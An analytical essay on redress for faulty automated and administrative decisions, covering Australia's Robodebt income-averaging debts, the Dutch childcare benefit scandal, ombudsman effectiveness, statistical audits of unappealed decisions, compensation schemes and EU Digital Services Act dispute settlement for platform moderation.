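Suppose Mia is out of work for the first half of the year and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. She then finds a job that pays A$1,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 in a fortnight. She earns A$13,000 over the year, an average of A$500 a fortnight.

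| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's income in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | A$500 | A$300 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$3,900 |
| Benefit Centrelink paid | A$6,500 | A$6,500 |
| Debt | none | A$2,600 |

The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, so Mia would owe A$2,860 for having found a job.

Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but people on benefits often have irregular work, and the law encourages them to take it. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* quotes the social policy professor Peter Whiteford, who counted more than 20 changes to the law since 1980 meant to encourage part-time and casual work. With uneven earnings, averaging can even hide part of a real overpayment, for example when a person claims all year and earns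 A$300 a fortnight for only half of it.

DHS had good evidence of the problem before the full launch. The Royal Commission found that if the pilot results held at full scale, about 60% of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging.

### Recipients had to disprove the debt

Before Robodebt, Centrelink averaged income only in limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement that the average matched their real income. Compliance officers examined the file, talked to the recipient and, if necessary, used their legal powers to get information from the employer. Under Robodebt, Centrelink could raise a debt based on the tax office's figure alone unless the recipient produced evidence to contradict it.

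This reversed the burden of proof. A lawyer quoted in LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* explains that Centrelink had to be satisfied that it had overpaid a person in a particular fortnight, which no yearly average could show. Mia would now have to show that she had not been overpaid, using payslips that nobody had told her to keep. They could be up to five years old and come from an employer that had since closed.

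Centrelink also made it hard to ask for help. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes letters that had no phone number and did not explain how the debt had arisen. It cites evidence that Centrelink refused to review debts unless people supplied payslips or bank statements. A whistleblower told a journalist that staff could not check the system's results against evidence people had already provided. *Robodebt* (barnoldlaw, 2022) quotes a recipient who told a Senate committee that officials had said her situation had changed: "my circumstances haven't changed. How do you fight that?"

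If current claimants did not agree to a repayment plan within 28 days, DHS began to deduct money from their benefits. It could take former claimants' tax refunds, and some people were threatened with an order forbidding them to leave the country. The Royal Commission later recommended that staff not start or continue recovering a debt while somebody is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows this. That rule would have protected Mia if she disputed the debt, but not if she gave up looking for the payslips and paid.

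### Why the tribunal's rulings changed nothing

People who disputed a debt could eventually appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT), an independent body that could decide the case afresh. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who had served on the tribunal and its predecessors for almost 40 years, ruled that debts based on averaging were unlawful. He ruled the same way in four more cases that year. According to the Goulburn Post, he found that averaging lacked "sufficient strength of evidence" and that recipients had no duty to supply payslips to avoid a debt.

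Other tribunal members mostly agreed with Carney. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports the Royal Commission's count of 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that an averaged debt was accurate, against 114 in which it accepted averaging. So the government lost on the central issue in about 79% of these cases. The Commission added that the 114 rulings, unlike Carney's, did not address whether the law permitted averaging.

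A tribunal decision binds the department only in the case it decides. DHS could have appealed to the AAT's second tier if it thought Carney was wrong, but it neither appealed nor applied his reasoning to anyone else. The Commission wrote that DHS "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". First-tier hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish the results, whereas an appeal would have made the argument public. By accepting each loss, DHS gave up only one debt at a time and avoided that scrutiny, much as late payments allegedly kept Medicare patients' cases from reaching a judge.

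Some officials did not read the rulings. In The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), the manager of the appeals branch says that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person per year. The staff no doubt had other work, but they needed only to notice that the same argument kept winning. One of the manager's colleagues had warned in an email that leaving a "zero-debt" ruling unappealed would "open up Pandora's box".

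Carney's appointment was not renewed in September 2017. The Commission found too little evidence to infer that this was meant to prevent scrutiny. Leaving the tribunal freed him to publish. His 2018 article and another tribunal decision led the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy, to ask outside solicitors for advice. Their draft advice of August 2018 concluded that averaging was impermissible. The department never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.

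The scheme ended after two women went to the Federal Court in 2019. The government reduced the first woman's debt to zero and conceded the second case that November. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) dates the start of heavy public criticism to three years earlier.

### What the Commonwealth Ombudsman missed

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australia's federal government, opened an inquiry into Robodebt in January 2017. The office seemed well placed to do what the tribunal couldn't, because it could examine the whole system and publish its findings.

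The Ombudsman's report, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), came out in April. The office's summary, *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2017), lists poor usability, transparency, planning and communication, and acknowledges that these affected the quality of decisions. But the report concluded that the system was "capable of accurately calculating the debt" (quoted in Computerworld's *Ombudsman*, 2017). This was true in the narrow sense that Mia's A$2,600 is calculated accurately from the assumption that she earned A$500 a fortnight.

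The report made eight recommendations, and the department agreed to all of them. In a follow-up in April 2019, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) welcomed "significant progress". Seven months later the government abandoned income averaging. The department could write clearer letters and build a better website, as the Ombudsman wanted, and still bill people for debts they didn't owe.

This was partly because the departments deceived the Ombudsman. DSS withheld from the investigators 2014 legal advice that averaging would be unlawful. It also told them, falsely, that DHS had adjusted the scheme to address its concerns. When the Ombudsman raised legality again in 2018, officials said that averaging used the best available evidence. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later investigated six people referred by the Royal Commission. Canberra Daily's *Revealed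 secret robodebt scandal report made public* reports that the anti-corruption commission found a former deputy secretary had engaged in corrupt conduct by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission did not refer her to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence.

The deception doesn't excuse the office entirely. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *AIAL OCI Speech and Paper*, written after the 2017 report, identifies a shift in how DHS established facts and in the quality of information it would act on. That shift was the central problem, and the office had noticed it without the hidden advice. It could have said that the legal question was open and pressed for a ruling, though its silence on legality is defensible because an ombudsman isn't a court and could be wrong about a disputed point of law. It also called the calculations accurate, which gave ministers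 a finding they could quote.

### Risk scores and all-or-nothing recovery in the Netherlands

Parents in the Netherlands receive childcare benefit in advance from the tax administration, the Belastingdienst, and settle up after the end of the year. From 2013 the Belastingdienst used a self-learning model, trained on earlier correct and incorrect applications, to give each new application a risk score. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores without being told why the model had picked them. The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

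A high score only led an official to check the file. The damage came from how the Belastingdienst responded if the official found something missing. Parents had to pay part of the cost of childcare themselves. If they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, the agency decided they had no right to any benefit for that year and demanded all of it back.

Suppose a family has childcare costs of €12,000 and a benefit of €10,000, but receipts for only €11,800. If the benefit were reduced by the same fraction as the costs, the family would repay about €167. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it would owe the full €10,000. When a selection model sends more foreign parents' files for checking, the all-or-nothing rule ruins people, while a proportionate rule would limit the harm.

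The risk model didn't select every victim. In 2014 officials suspected fraud at a childminding agency called Dadim and stopped the benefits of parents who used it, before checking whether each family was entitled to them. Nextens describes how the recovery rule then affected one family. The Belastingdienst demanded repayment for 2014 because the family had not paid all its childcare costs. The family had not paid for September to December because the Belastingdienst had stopped the benefit meant to help cover those costs.

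Parents could object to the Belastingdienst and then go to court. In a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, a member described parents who faced demands for tens of thousands of euros while the Belastingdienst failed to deal with their objections in time. Parents who later asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text. The courts were little help, because the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted for years that the law required all-or-nothing recovery. It abandoned that interpretation in October 2019 and acknowledged two years later that it had kept to it for too long.

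The Dutch scandal is harder than Robodebt to reconcile with the view that independent review is enough. Australian tribunal members got the law right, and the department ignored them. The Dutch court was independent and could bind the tax authority, the Belastingdienst, but it upheld a rule that the court itself later abandoned. If an AI agent applies a harsh rule correctly, a reviewer who asks only whether the agent followed the rule will reject every appeal.

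### The ombudsman who was right

The Dutch National Ombudsman went further than the Australian one. Its report on the Dadim cases, *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("No power play but fair play"; van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, 2017), appeared on 9 August 2017. It called the treatment of 232 families disproportionately harsh and recommended that the Belastingdienst apologise and compensate them.

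The Ombudsman's report was followed mostly by correspondence. A month later, officials sent the responsible minister a memo on the legal consequences of apologising to citizens, Ministerie van Financiën's *Rapport Nationale ombudsman over gastouderopvang de juridische gevolgen van excuses aan burgers* (2017). The Belastingdienst replied to the report in November and met the Ombudsman's staff in January, a meeting that Belastingdienst's *Reactie op uw vragen* (2018) describes as constructive. In April the Ombudsman wrote again to ask about the apologies and how many parents had lodged objections and appeals. Belastingdienst's *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (2018), dated 14 May, is the reply.

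When the Council of State later ruled in favour of the family in Nextens's account, the Ombudsman again asked the minister to offer a solution to all the affected families, by then 235. The government accepted the case for compensating them only in late 2019, after an advisory committee had also recommended it. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The Belastingdienst had already received the same advice from its own legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, who is now the minister in charge of compensation. In March 2017, five months before the Ombudsman's report, she wrote a memo saying that the agency had treated the Dadim parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her managers set it aside.

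### What makes an ombudsman effective

In 2001, the Dutch legal scholar Marc Hertogh compared the Dutch ombudsman with the administrative courts and argued that cooperation and continuing contact could change official policy more than binding judgments did. The British scholars Carol Harlow and Richard Rawlings distinguish between an ombudsman's fire-fighting, which settles individual grievances, and fire-watching, which looks for the conditions that cause them. A common criticism is that ombudsmen spend most of their time on fire-fighting and become another complaints department, while the practice that produces the complaints continues.

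An ombudsman's success is often measured by the share of recommendations that the organisation accepts. That share can be high even when little changes, as with Robodebt, where DHS accepted all eight recommendations. It is also highest for ombudsmen who recommend only easy changes. A better measure would be how many people got a different result afterwards. By that measure, the Australian report achieved little, and the Dutch report achieved not much more in its first two years.

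The power to investigate without a complaint is also essential for automated decisions, because people who receive the same wrong decision rarely know about each other. The Australian and Dutch ombudsmen have this power. Britain's Parliamentary Ombudsman has long worked without it, and so depends on the minority who complain. But the power only allows an ombudsman to start an investigation, and the Australian inquiry still depended on officials to hand over the documents.

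The Royal Commission therefore recommended that agency heads and staff have a legal duty to use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman, and that the Ombudsman have a further power to obtain information, modelled on the Auditor-General's. It also wanted the Ombudsman to keep a log of communications with the agency, and each agency's legal division to oversee its replies. The role for legal divisions is a little surprising, since the Commission also found that DHS's chief lawyer knew about the deception and did nothing. A log and an enforceable duty look more useful. The Commission also wanted the Ombudsman to be able to refer questions to the new tribunal replacing the AAT, which is a good solution when an ombudsman has doubts about the law but no authority to settle them.

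The power to make binding orders would have helped in the Netherlands but not in Australia. The Dutch Ombudsman had reached the right conclusion, and an order to pay would have saved the families two years of waiting. In Australia, binding orders would only have forced the Department of Human Services to carry out eight recommendations it had already accepted. When the Australian Ombudsman followed up, it asked whether the department had implemented those recommendations and achieved their intended outcomes. It could also have checked 100 recent debts to find out whether people owed the money.

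### Correcting every case at once

When the Australian government gave up on averaging, it issued refunds without waiting for everyone to appeal. It refunded A$746 million to some 381,000 people, about A$1,960 each on average, and wrote off debts as well, in total A$1.751 billion. The 431 tribunal rulings amount to roughly one for every 880 people who got a refund.

Once a reviewer reverses a decision, somebody should ask whether the reason applies to other people, search the records for every decision with the same fault, and reopen those decisions. The government could have started doing this in 2017. If the records show the right answer, the operator can correct the decision. Otherwise, it can send the person a provisional result in their favour. Ruth's insurer could search for refused claims in which the date on the ticket differs from the date in the flight record, and most of those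 passengers would not need to appeal.

Reopening cases on this scale is expensive, and some of the 381,000 people had probably received too much in benefits, so the refund gave them money they weren't owed. That seems acceptable when the government can't tell who they were because it chose not to collect the evidence. It could still have tried to prove individual debts properly afterwards.

An operator that reopens old cases should also suspend the part of the system that causes the fault, because new cases will keep arising until the fault is fixed. Suspending debt recovery does little harm, since a genuine debt can wait a few months. If the system decides whether to pay people, payments must continue during the suspension or a person must take over the decisions. The Belastingdienst instead suspended the Dadim parents' payments while continuing to use the same methods.

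Operators are unlikely to do any of this willingly. The Royal Commission recommended that the agencies identify significant tribunal rulings and bring them to senior officials, and that the new tribunal publish first-tier rulings that involve important points of law or policy. The government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Government Response*, 2023). These changes would make it harder for a department to say it didn't know about a ruling, but they would not oblige it to act.

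A stricter rule would give an operator a fixed time after losing on a general point, perhaps 28 days, either to appeal or to apply the ruling to everyone in the same position. DHS would have had to choose in April 2017. An appeal would have resolved the doubt, and if DHS had lost, the scheme could have ended more than two years earlier. Under this rule, departments would appeal more often, and the person who won the first case could face a longer dispute. The operator should therefore pay her at once and bear the costs of the appeal.

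### Auditing decisions nobody appealed

All of this depends on someone winning an appeal. Checking a random sample of decisions, as suggested for Ruth's insurer, can reveal a fault even when nobody has won one. Suppose an agency raises 50,000 debts with an automated system, and people appeal 2,500 of them. An independent reviewer draws 400 of the other 47,500 at random, investigates each one properly and finds that 120 (30%) are wrong.

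Another sample of 400 would give a slightly different figure. The usual margin of error, at 95% confidence, is

*1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.045*

where *p* is the error rate in the sample and *n* is its size. The true rate therefore probably lies between 25.5% and 34.5%, which means between about 12,100 and 16,400 wrong debts that nobody appealed. The best single estimate is 14,250. Even if all 2,500 appeals were justified and succeeded, they would correct only about 15% of the wrong debts.

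A sample of 400 would be about as informative for five million debts as for 50,000, because the total number hardly affects precision when it is much larger than the sample. At three hours a case, the audit would take 1,200 hours, compared with 142,500 hours to investigate every unappealed debt.

The same 400 files can also show where the fault is. Suppose half the debts rest on averaged income and half on payslips or bank records:

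| Basis of the debt | Debts in the sample | Wrong | Error rate | Estimated wrong debts among the 47,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged income | 200 | 110 | 55% | 13,060 |
| Payslips or bank records | 200 | 10 | 5% | 1,190 |

The agency should now suspend averaging and reopen the 23,750 debts that relied on it. That would cover about 92% of the incorrect debts with half the work of reopening every debt.

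Somebody has to decide the consequences of an audit before seeing its results. A regulator might require suspension whenever the bottom of the range is above 10%, which it easily is here. Without such a rule, an audit can end up like DHS's pilot, which gave ample warning but didn't stop the scheme.

The auditor's standard matters just as much. If DHS staff had audited Robodebt under DHS's own instructions, they would have averaged the income again and got the same debts. The auditor has to check whether the person legally owed the money. If neither side has the payslips, the auditor should treat the debt as unproven, because the agency is the one claiming it. The Royal Commission proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions for their technical aspects, fairness, bias and usability. That body should also check whether the decisions are lawful.

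### Compensation up to 2026

Refunds are easy to calculate because the agency knows how much it took. It is much harder to put a value on years of stress, a lost job or a broken marriage, and Australia and the Netherlands have both been slow to do so.

Australia first settled a class action over robodebt in November 2020, for A$112 million, on the day the trial was due to begin. Evidence from the Royal Commission later led lawyers to challenge that settlement, and the Federal Court approved a second one in June 2026 (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). About 125,000 people will share A$475 million, an average of about A$3,800 each. The target for payment is the end of 2026, at least seven years after the scheme stopped (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). In September, Parliament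 passed a law to exempt the money from tax and benefit income tests (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). Without it, the government might have taken back part of the compensation through the benefits system. The lawsuit's funder has appealed over its own payout (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

The Dutch government has tried to assess each family's loss. It first paid a flat €30,000 to recognised victims, of whom there are now more than 40,000, and promised more to those who had lost more. The government's progress letter for the first half of 2026, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (1848.nl, 2026), reports that nearly all the full assessments of parents' cases are finished. The delays are now in the claims for additional damage.

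Parents can make these claims in two ways. They can tell their story to SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, which works out an amount, or they can list their losses in a government portal called MijnHerstel. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that the portal can produce an offer within a month and that SGH takes three times as long, after a wait in some regions. Both use the same principles. Four out of five parents nevertheless choose SGH. They may expect more money, want somebody to listen, or not trust another government website.

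SGH cannot keep up with its claims. *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Moinat, 2026), a set of questions from a member of parliament, says claims wait 180 days before SGH takes them up. *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (Hart van Nederland, 2026) reports that SGH completes about 300 claims a month and needs to complete at least 675 to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. That target implies about 10,000 claims over the 15 months from October 2026, which would take until the middle of 2029 at the current pace. Palmen has set up a taskforce to speed up the work, and *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (Enneking, 2026) describes a bill to clarify the steps and deadlines.

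Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that the government is expected to miss the 2027 goal and that a year's delay would cost about €200 million. Parents have started claiming penalty payments because their cases are taking too long. Palmen has resisted extending the deadline, partly because the existing one protects parents. British claimants waiting for a reconsideration have no similar way to press for a decision, although penalties won't help much if the organisation lacks the staff to work faster.

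A flat payment is quick but unfair to people with large losses. An individual assessment is fairer in principle, but the money may arrive after the children have grown up. The sensible compromise is to pay everyone a basic sum automatically and let people apply for more. Australia seems not to have done this. In October 2026, the government invited more than 50,000 people to apply for compensation because it had unlawfully suspended their Centrelink payments, according to Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026). Some of them will not apply, even though the government already knew who they were.

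## Social media moderation in the EU and rulings that platforms can ignore

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, lets people take a dispute with a social media platform to an independent reviewer, but the platform can ignore the ruling. At Appeals Centre Europe, one of the organisations that hear these disputes, users won 88% of the cases decided in the year to March 2026. In four out of five of those wins, the platform hadn't sent the post or account in question, so the reviewers ruled for the user without examining it.

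### Four ways to object, in any order

When a platform such as Facebook or TikTok removes a post or suspends an account, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires it to send the user a statement of reasons that includes the ways to object. Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform may use software to help decide the complaint, but may not decide it solely by automated means. Article 21 lets the user go to an out-of-court dispute settlement body, an organisation that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. The user can also go to court.

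Users don't have to take these steps in order. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* describes the outside body as an additional opportunity. CTU's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*, a guide from the Czech telecoms regulator, adds that the user can go to court at any time. A Facebook user who skips the internal appeal can still sue, whereas an American prisoner who skips the prison's internal appeal loses that right.

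Someone who reports another person's post has the same rights if the platform leaves it up. A complainant may therefore want their own post restored or someone else's removed.

The outside body has 90 days to decide, or 180 in complex cases. Users pay nothing or a small fee. CCIA Europe's *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024), a paper from a technology industry association, points out that the platform usually pays the body's fee whatever the outcome. If the user wins, the platform also pays the user's reasonable expenses. The platform must deal with the body in good faith but doesn't have to follow the body's recommendation.

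### What 165 million complaints leave out

The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, reported in February 2026 that users had contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' internal systems. The platforms had reversed about 30% of them, or roughly 50 million, which is far more than any outside reviewer could correct.

The two totals don't show how many wrong decisions went uncontested. The 30% isn't an error rate, for the same reasons as at Ruth's insurer. The roughly 115 million decisions that were upheld may have been right, or the review may have been careless. A single average also gives a deleted comment the same weight as a closed business account, and it doesn't show how long people waited, even though a shop that gets its page back in January has missed the Christmas trade.

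These figures omit people who never find the complaint form. The best way to learn about them is to test the system. HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports people who face abuse online, did this between April 2024 and July 2025. It reported illegal content to the largest platforms, then pursued internal complaints and outside disputes.

In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, did not let users challenge its decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). In *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* ("Meta makes superficial improvements"), Ströbele Romero (2026) gives the example of users who could not attach documents to their appeals, even to prove that a Facebook page belonged to them.

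The European Commission announced on 30 November 2026 that changes offered by Meta were now legally binding (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta has four months to carry them out. According to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026), users who appeal will be able to explain their case in a text box and attach up to three files, and reporting illegal content will take two clicks instead of 11 to 20.

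The text box could matter more than it seems, because a moderator who sees only the same post again has little reason to change the decision. British disability claimants did better when officials asked them for new evidence instead of rereading the same papers. But the commitments don't guarantee that anybody will carefully read what users write, and they don't oblige Meta to follow an outside body's rulings. The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing the case did not mean it had found that Meta complies with all the rules on reporting.

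The outside bodies say that platforms also do little to tell users about them. In July 2025 their network asked TikTok to make the option easier to find. TikTok replied that it expected to make changes by the end of the year. The network asked again in December and received no answer.

### How Appeals Centre Europe decides a dispute

*The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) counts eleven certified dispute bodies. Ireland's regulator certified Appeals Centre Europe, which covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The centre started with a grant from a Meta-funded trust, but it has criticized Meta bluntly.

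The user fills in a short form. If the dispute falls within the Centre's scope, the Centre asks the platform for the post or, if the account was suspended, the last post that led to the suspension. The Centre's staff then decide whether the platform followed its own rules, taking human rights into account. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may make a **default decision**, a ruling for the user because the platform did not supply what the review needed. If Ruth's insurer belonged to a scheme like this and never sent the flight record, she would win by default but might still not get her $600.

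According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026*, the Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. The rest lacked information or concerned matters it doesn't handle, such as hacked accounts and copyright. By the end of March it had made about 10,300 decisions, taking 65 days on average. Of these, 72% were default decisions. The Centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases it examined.

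The types of dispute differ a great deal. In the table, the first two figures for suspended accounts are estimates, found by subtracting the other types from the total.

| What the platform did | Decisions | Made by default | Examined | Platform overturned, if examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left up a post somebody reported | 3,200 | 1,100 | 2,100 | 63% |
| Removed the user's post | 1,800 | 1,200 | 600 | 52% |
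| Suspended the user's account | about 5,200 | about 5,000 | under 150 | 35% |
| All | 10,285 | 7,378 | 2,907 | 59% |

Defaults are least common when the post is still online, probably because the Centre can then look at it directly. Once a platform has removed a post or closed an account, usually only the platform has the evidence. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, had a similar experience. In cases about restricted content where it needed the platform to send the material, it decided 66% on the basis of missing information, nearly all in the user's favour.

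About three-quarters of the examined cases came from people who wanted somebody else's post removed, so the 59% mostly reflects their results. Three civil society groups in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium brought more than 1,000 of the examined disputes, nearly all about hate speech, and the Centre sided with them 68% of the time. Without their cases, the overall rate would be about 54%. Groups like these know the rules and choose their examples, so their success shows that platforms leave up a lot of posts they ought to remove, but it can't be used to estimate what share of moderation decisions is wrong.

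Of every 100 disputes that arrived, then, about 52 were eligible, 12 led to a ruling by somebody who had examined the content, and 7 led to such a ruling in the user's favour. (Around 2,000 eligible disputes were still waiting for a decision.)

### Why nobody examined the suspended accounts

The Centre began accepting disputes over account suspensions in mid-2025, and they soon became its biggest category. Losing an account can mean losing photographs, contacts or an income. Yet in more than 4,600 eligible disputes over Facebook and Instagram suspensions, Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100.

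One reason is a disagreement about what the law covers. Article 20 applies when a platform acts because of "information provided by the recipients", meaning the users, and Article 21 refers back to it. Platforms often reply that they suspended an account because of the user's *behaviour*, and that there is therefore no dispute for an outside body to hear.

The argument is sometimes right. ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), a position paper from the dispute bodies, accepts that a platform may close an account for spreading malware or logging in from a blocked device, and that such cases fall outside Article 21. But the paper objects to two common uses of the argument:

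- A platform may count each forbidden post as a "strike" and suspend the account after several strikes. The platform calls the pattern behaviour, but each strike depends on a judgment about a post.
- A platform may suspend somebody for impersonation. People usually impersonate others with a name, a picture and posts, all of which are information.

The network says this broad reading has kept thousands of cases from review. Its argument is especially persuasive about strikes, because the broad reading lets a platform avoid review of its most serious penalty by imposing it for several posts instead of one. Reviewing strikes properly would also take more material than the Centre now asks for. Suppose a platform suspends Tomas after five strikes. The fifth post may well have broken the rules, but if the second and third didn't, he should still have his account. A reviewer who sees only the fifth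 post would uphold the suspension.

Platforms don't always say which situation they think applies. The network reproduces a refusal that cites a breach of "account integrity and authenticity" policies without naming the post, the rule or the evidence. The network says Meta has no single policy by that name.

Privacy is a stronger objection to sharing content with reviewers in some cases than in others. A reviewer judging a reply in an argument may need to read the whole thread, including other people's comments. Platforms say they are unsure that data protection law lets them share it, while the dispute bodies answer that the DSA's duty to cooperate provides a legal basis. The objection seems weaker when a user asks a reviewer to look at her own post. YouTube sent Appeals Centre Europe nothing in the Centre's first reporting period, and a spokesperson said in *YouTube, platforms not cooperating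 enough on EU content disputes* that the Centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards. The two have since signed a data-sharing agreement and YouTube has begun to send content, so that obstacle could be overcome.

In other cases the platform says it can't find the content, even though the user has supplied the details that the Centre and the platforms agreed were enough. This may be true. Eder, Russo and colleagues say in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that some platforms struggle to follow a moderation decision through their own systems from start to finish. But it is a weak defence, because if a platform can't find the post for which it closed an account, its staff can't have checked the decision properly when the user first complained.

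### From winning to being restored

Appeals Centre Europe still doesn't get consistent information about what platforms do after it rules, though it can describe individual cases. In December 2025, a Czech photographer who takes artistic nudes complained that Facebook had removed a picture, although the nipples were blurred as Meta's rules require. The Centre agreed, and Meta restored the photograph in March. The Centre also ruled that TikTok should take down an AI-generated fake news report about the war in Ukraine, but the video was still online in mid-April.

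User Rights systematically asks platforms what they did, and Eder and colleagues report its two measures of effectiveness. The first is the share of cases in which the content ends up the way User Rights thinks it should. That includes cases where the platform conceded early, cases where it complied with a ruling against it, and cases where User Rights agreed with the platform, so no change was needed. The second is the share of cases in which the complainant gets the post or account restored, or the reported content removed, so it counts only the first two groups.

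| Platform | Outcome matches User Rights' view | Complainant gets what they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | nearly 90% | 69% |
| Meta | about 13% | under 7% |

LinkedIn scored 53% on the second measure, and the first measure was 64.9% across all platforms.

If both measures cover the same cases, the difference between them is the share in which User Rights sided with the platform, about 20% for TikTok and 6% for Meta. Complainants should therefore have won about 80% of the TikTok cases and 94% of the Meta cases. User Rights applied the same law to both platforms, but nearly seven out of eight winning complainants got what they wanted at TikTok, compared with at most about one in 13 at Meta.

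Default decisions may explain part of Meta's score. Meta could fairly say that a default doesn't show that a post was allowed, so it has no reason to put the post back. But defaults can't fully explain platforms' refusals, because platforms also ignore rulings by people who examined the content. Appeals Centre Europe sent Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube more than 1,000 decisions in the three civil society groups' cases. It knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out, and says they rejected the others or didn't reply. TikTok's good record with User Rights evidently doesn't extend to every appeals body or kind of dispute.

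Most of these numbers come from the dispute bodies, which have an interest in showing that platforms make mistakes and should cooperate more. Of the five people who wrote the article by Eder and colleagues, two work for User Rights and three for Tremau, a company that sells moderation software. Regulators can check the figures because the DSA requires platforms to publish how many disputes they faced, how these ended and what share of the decisions they carried out.

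### Settling before anybody rules

Many users who succeed at User Rights do so without a ruling. At the start of a case, the body sends the platform the user's explanation and invites it to reconsider. If the platform reverses its decision, User Rights records an "immediate remedy" and the case ends. This happened in 35.8% of completed cases. The share was more than half for one platform and about 2% for another. The Central European Appeals Hub, a smaller body in Slovakia, settled 16 of its 165 cases this way.

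Like the old Supplementary Benefit appeals in Britain, this spares the user from having to object a second time, and a platform can't delay the case by ignoring the invitation. A high settlement rate also suggests that the platform could have corrected many of these decisions when the user first complained, especially if it had asked for an explanation on its internal form. But a settlement produces no reasons, so a platform can restore one post and go on removing others like it.

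### A fee that doesn't depend on who was right

Platforms have a good complaint about fees. Before the DSA, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec ran a laboratory game that imitated content moderation and added an outside dispute process. Sullivan and colleagues, who write from the experience of an industry partnership of platforms, report that the process made the platforms' decisions more accurate. They add that, unlike under the DSA, rulings bound the platform and complainants paid a noticeable fee. If a complaint succeeded, the platform refunded the fee and paid the dispute body.

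Under the final law, rulings don't bind platforms, and the bodies that issue them can choose whether to charge users a fee. Since users can choose which body hears their case, a body that charges them loses business to one that doesn't. Appeals Centre Europe announced a €5 fee but never charged it. An Italian body dropped a €10 fee, and Hungary cut one of about €10 to zero in March 2026.

A platform therefore pays for each dispute, whether or not it made a mistake. Suppose 1,000 users bring disputes and the body charges €100 for each. (Both numbers are invented.)

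| | Platform wrong in 600 cases | Platform wrong in 200 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Platform pays every fee, as now | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| Platform pays only when it was wrong | €60,000 | €20,000 |

Under the second arrangement, the platform saves €40,000 by being right more often, whereas under the current one it saves nothing unless better moderation also leads to fewer disputes. Eder and colleagues expect it to, and they are probably right in the long run, but this incentive is much weaker because people also dispute correct decisions.

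Charging users would restore the incentive, but few people appeal as it is, and even a refundable €10 fee would put off some people with good cases. A body that depends on platforms' fees and competes for users does have a reason to welcome weak complaints and rule for the people who bring them. MLex's *Online platforms warn EU content-dispute system at risk of abuse, needs clarity* (2025) reports that Google, Meta and TikTok have raised similar worries about abuse and rising costs. Regulators could address this more directly by having a second body re-examine a random sample of each body's rulings and withdrawing certification from any that decides carelessly.

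### Should the rulings bind?

Lawmakers made the rulings non-binding partly because critics feared that private bodies would take over the work of courts. The fear is reasonable, since one side chooses the body and the other pays it, and eleven bodies may interpret the same rule differently.

The argument against binding rulings is strongest when the complainant wants a post taken down. The person who wrote the post isn't a party to the dispute and may not know about it. A binding ruling would let a private body order a platform to delete the post without hearing from that person. About three-quarters of the rulings that Appeals Centre Europe made after examining the content were in disputes of this kind.

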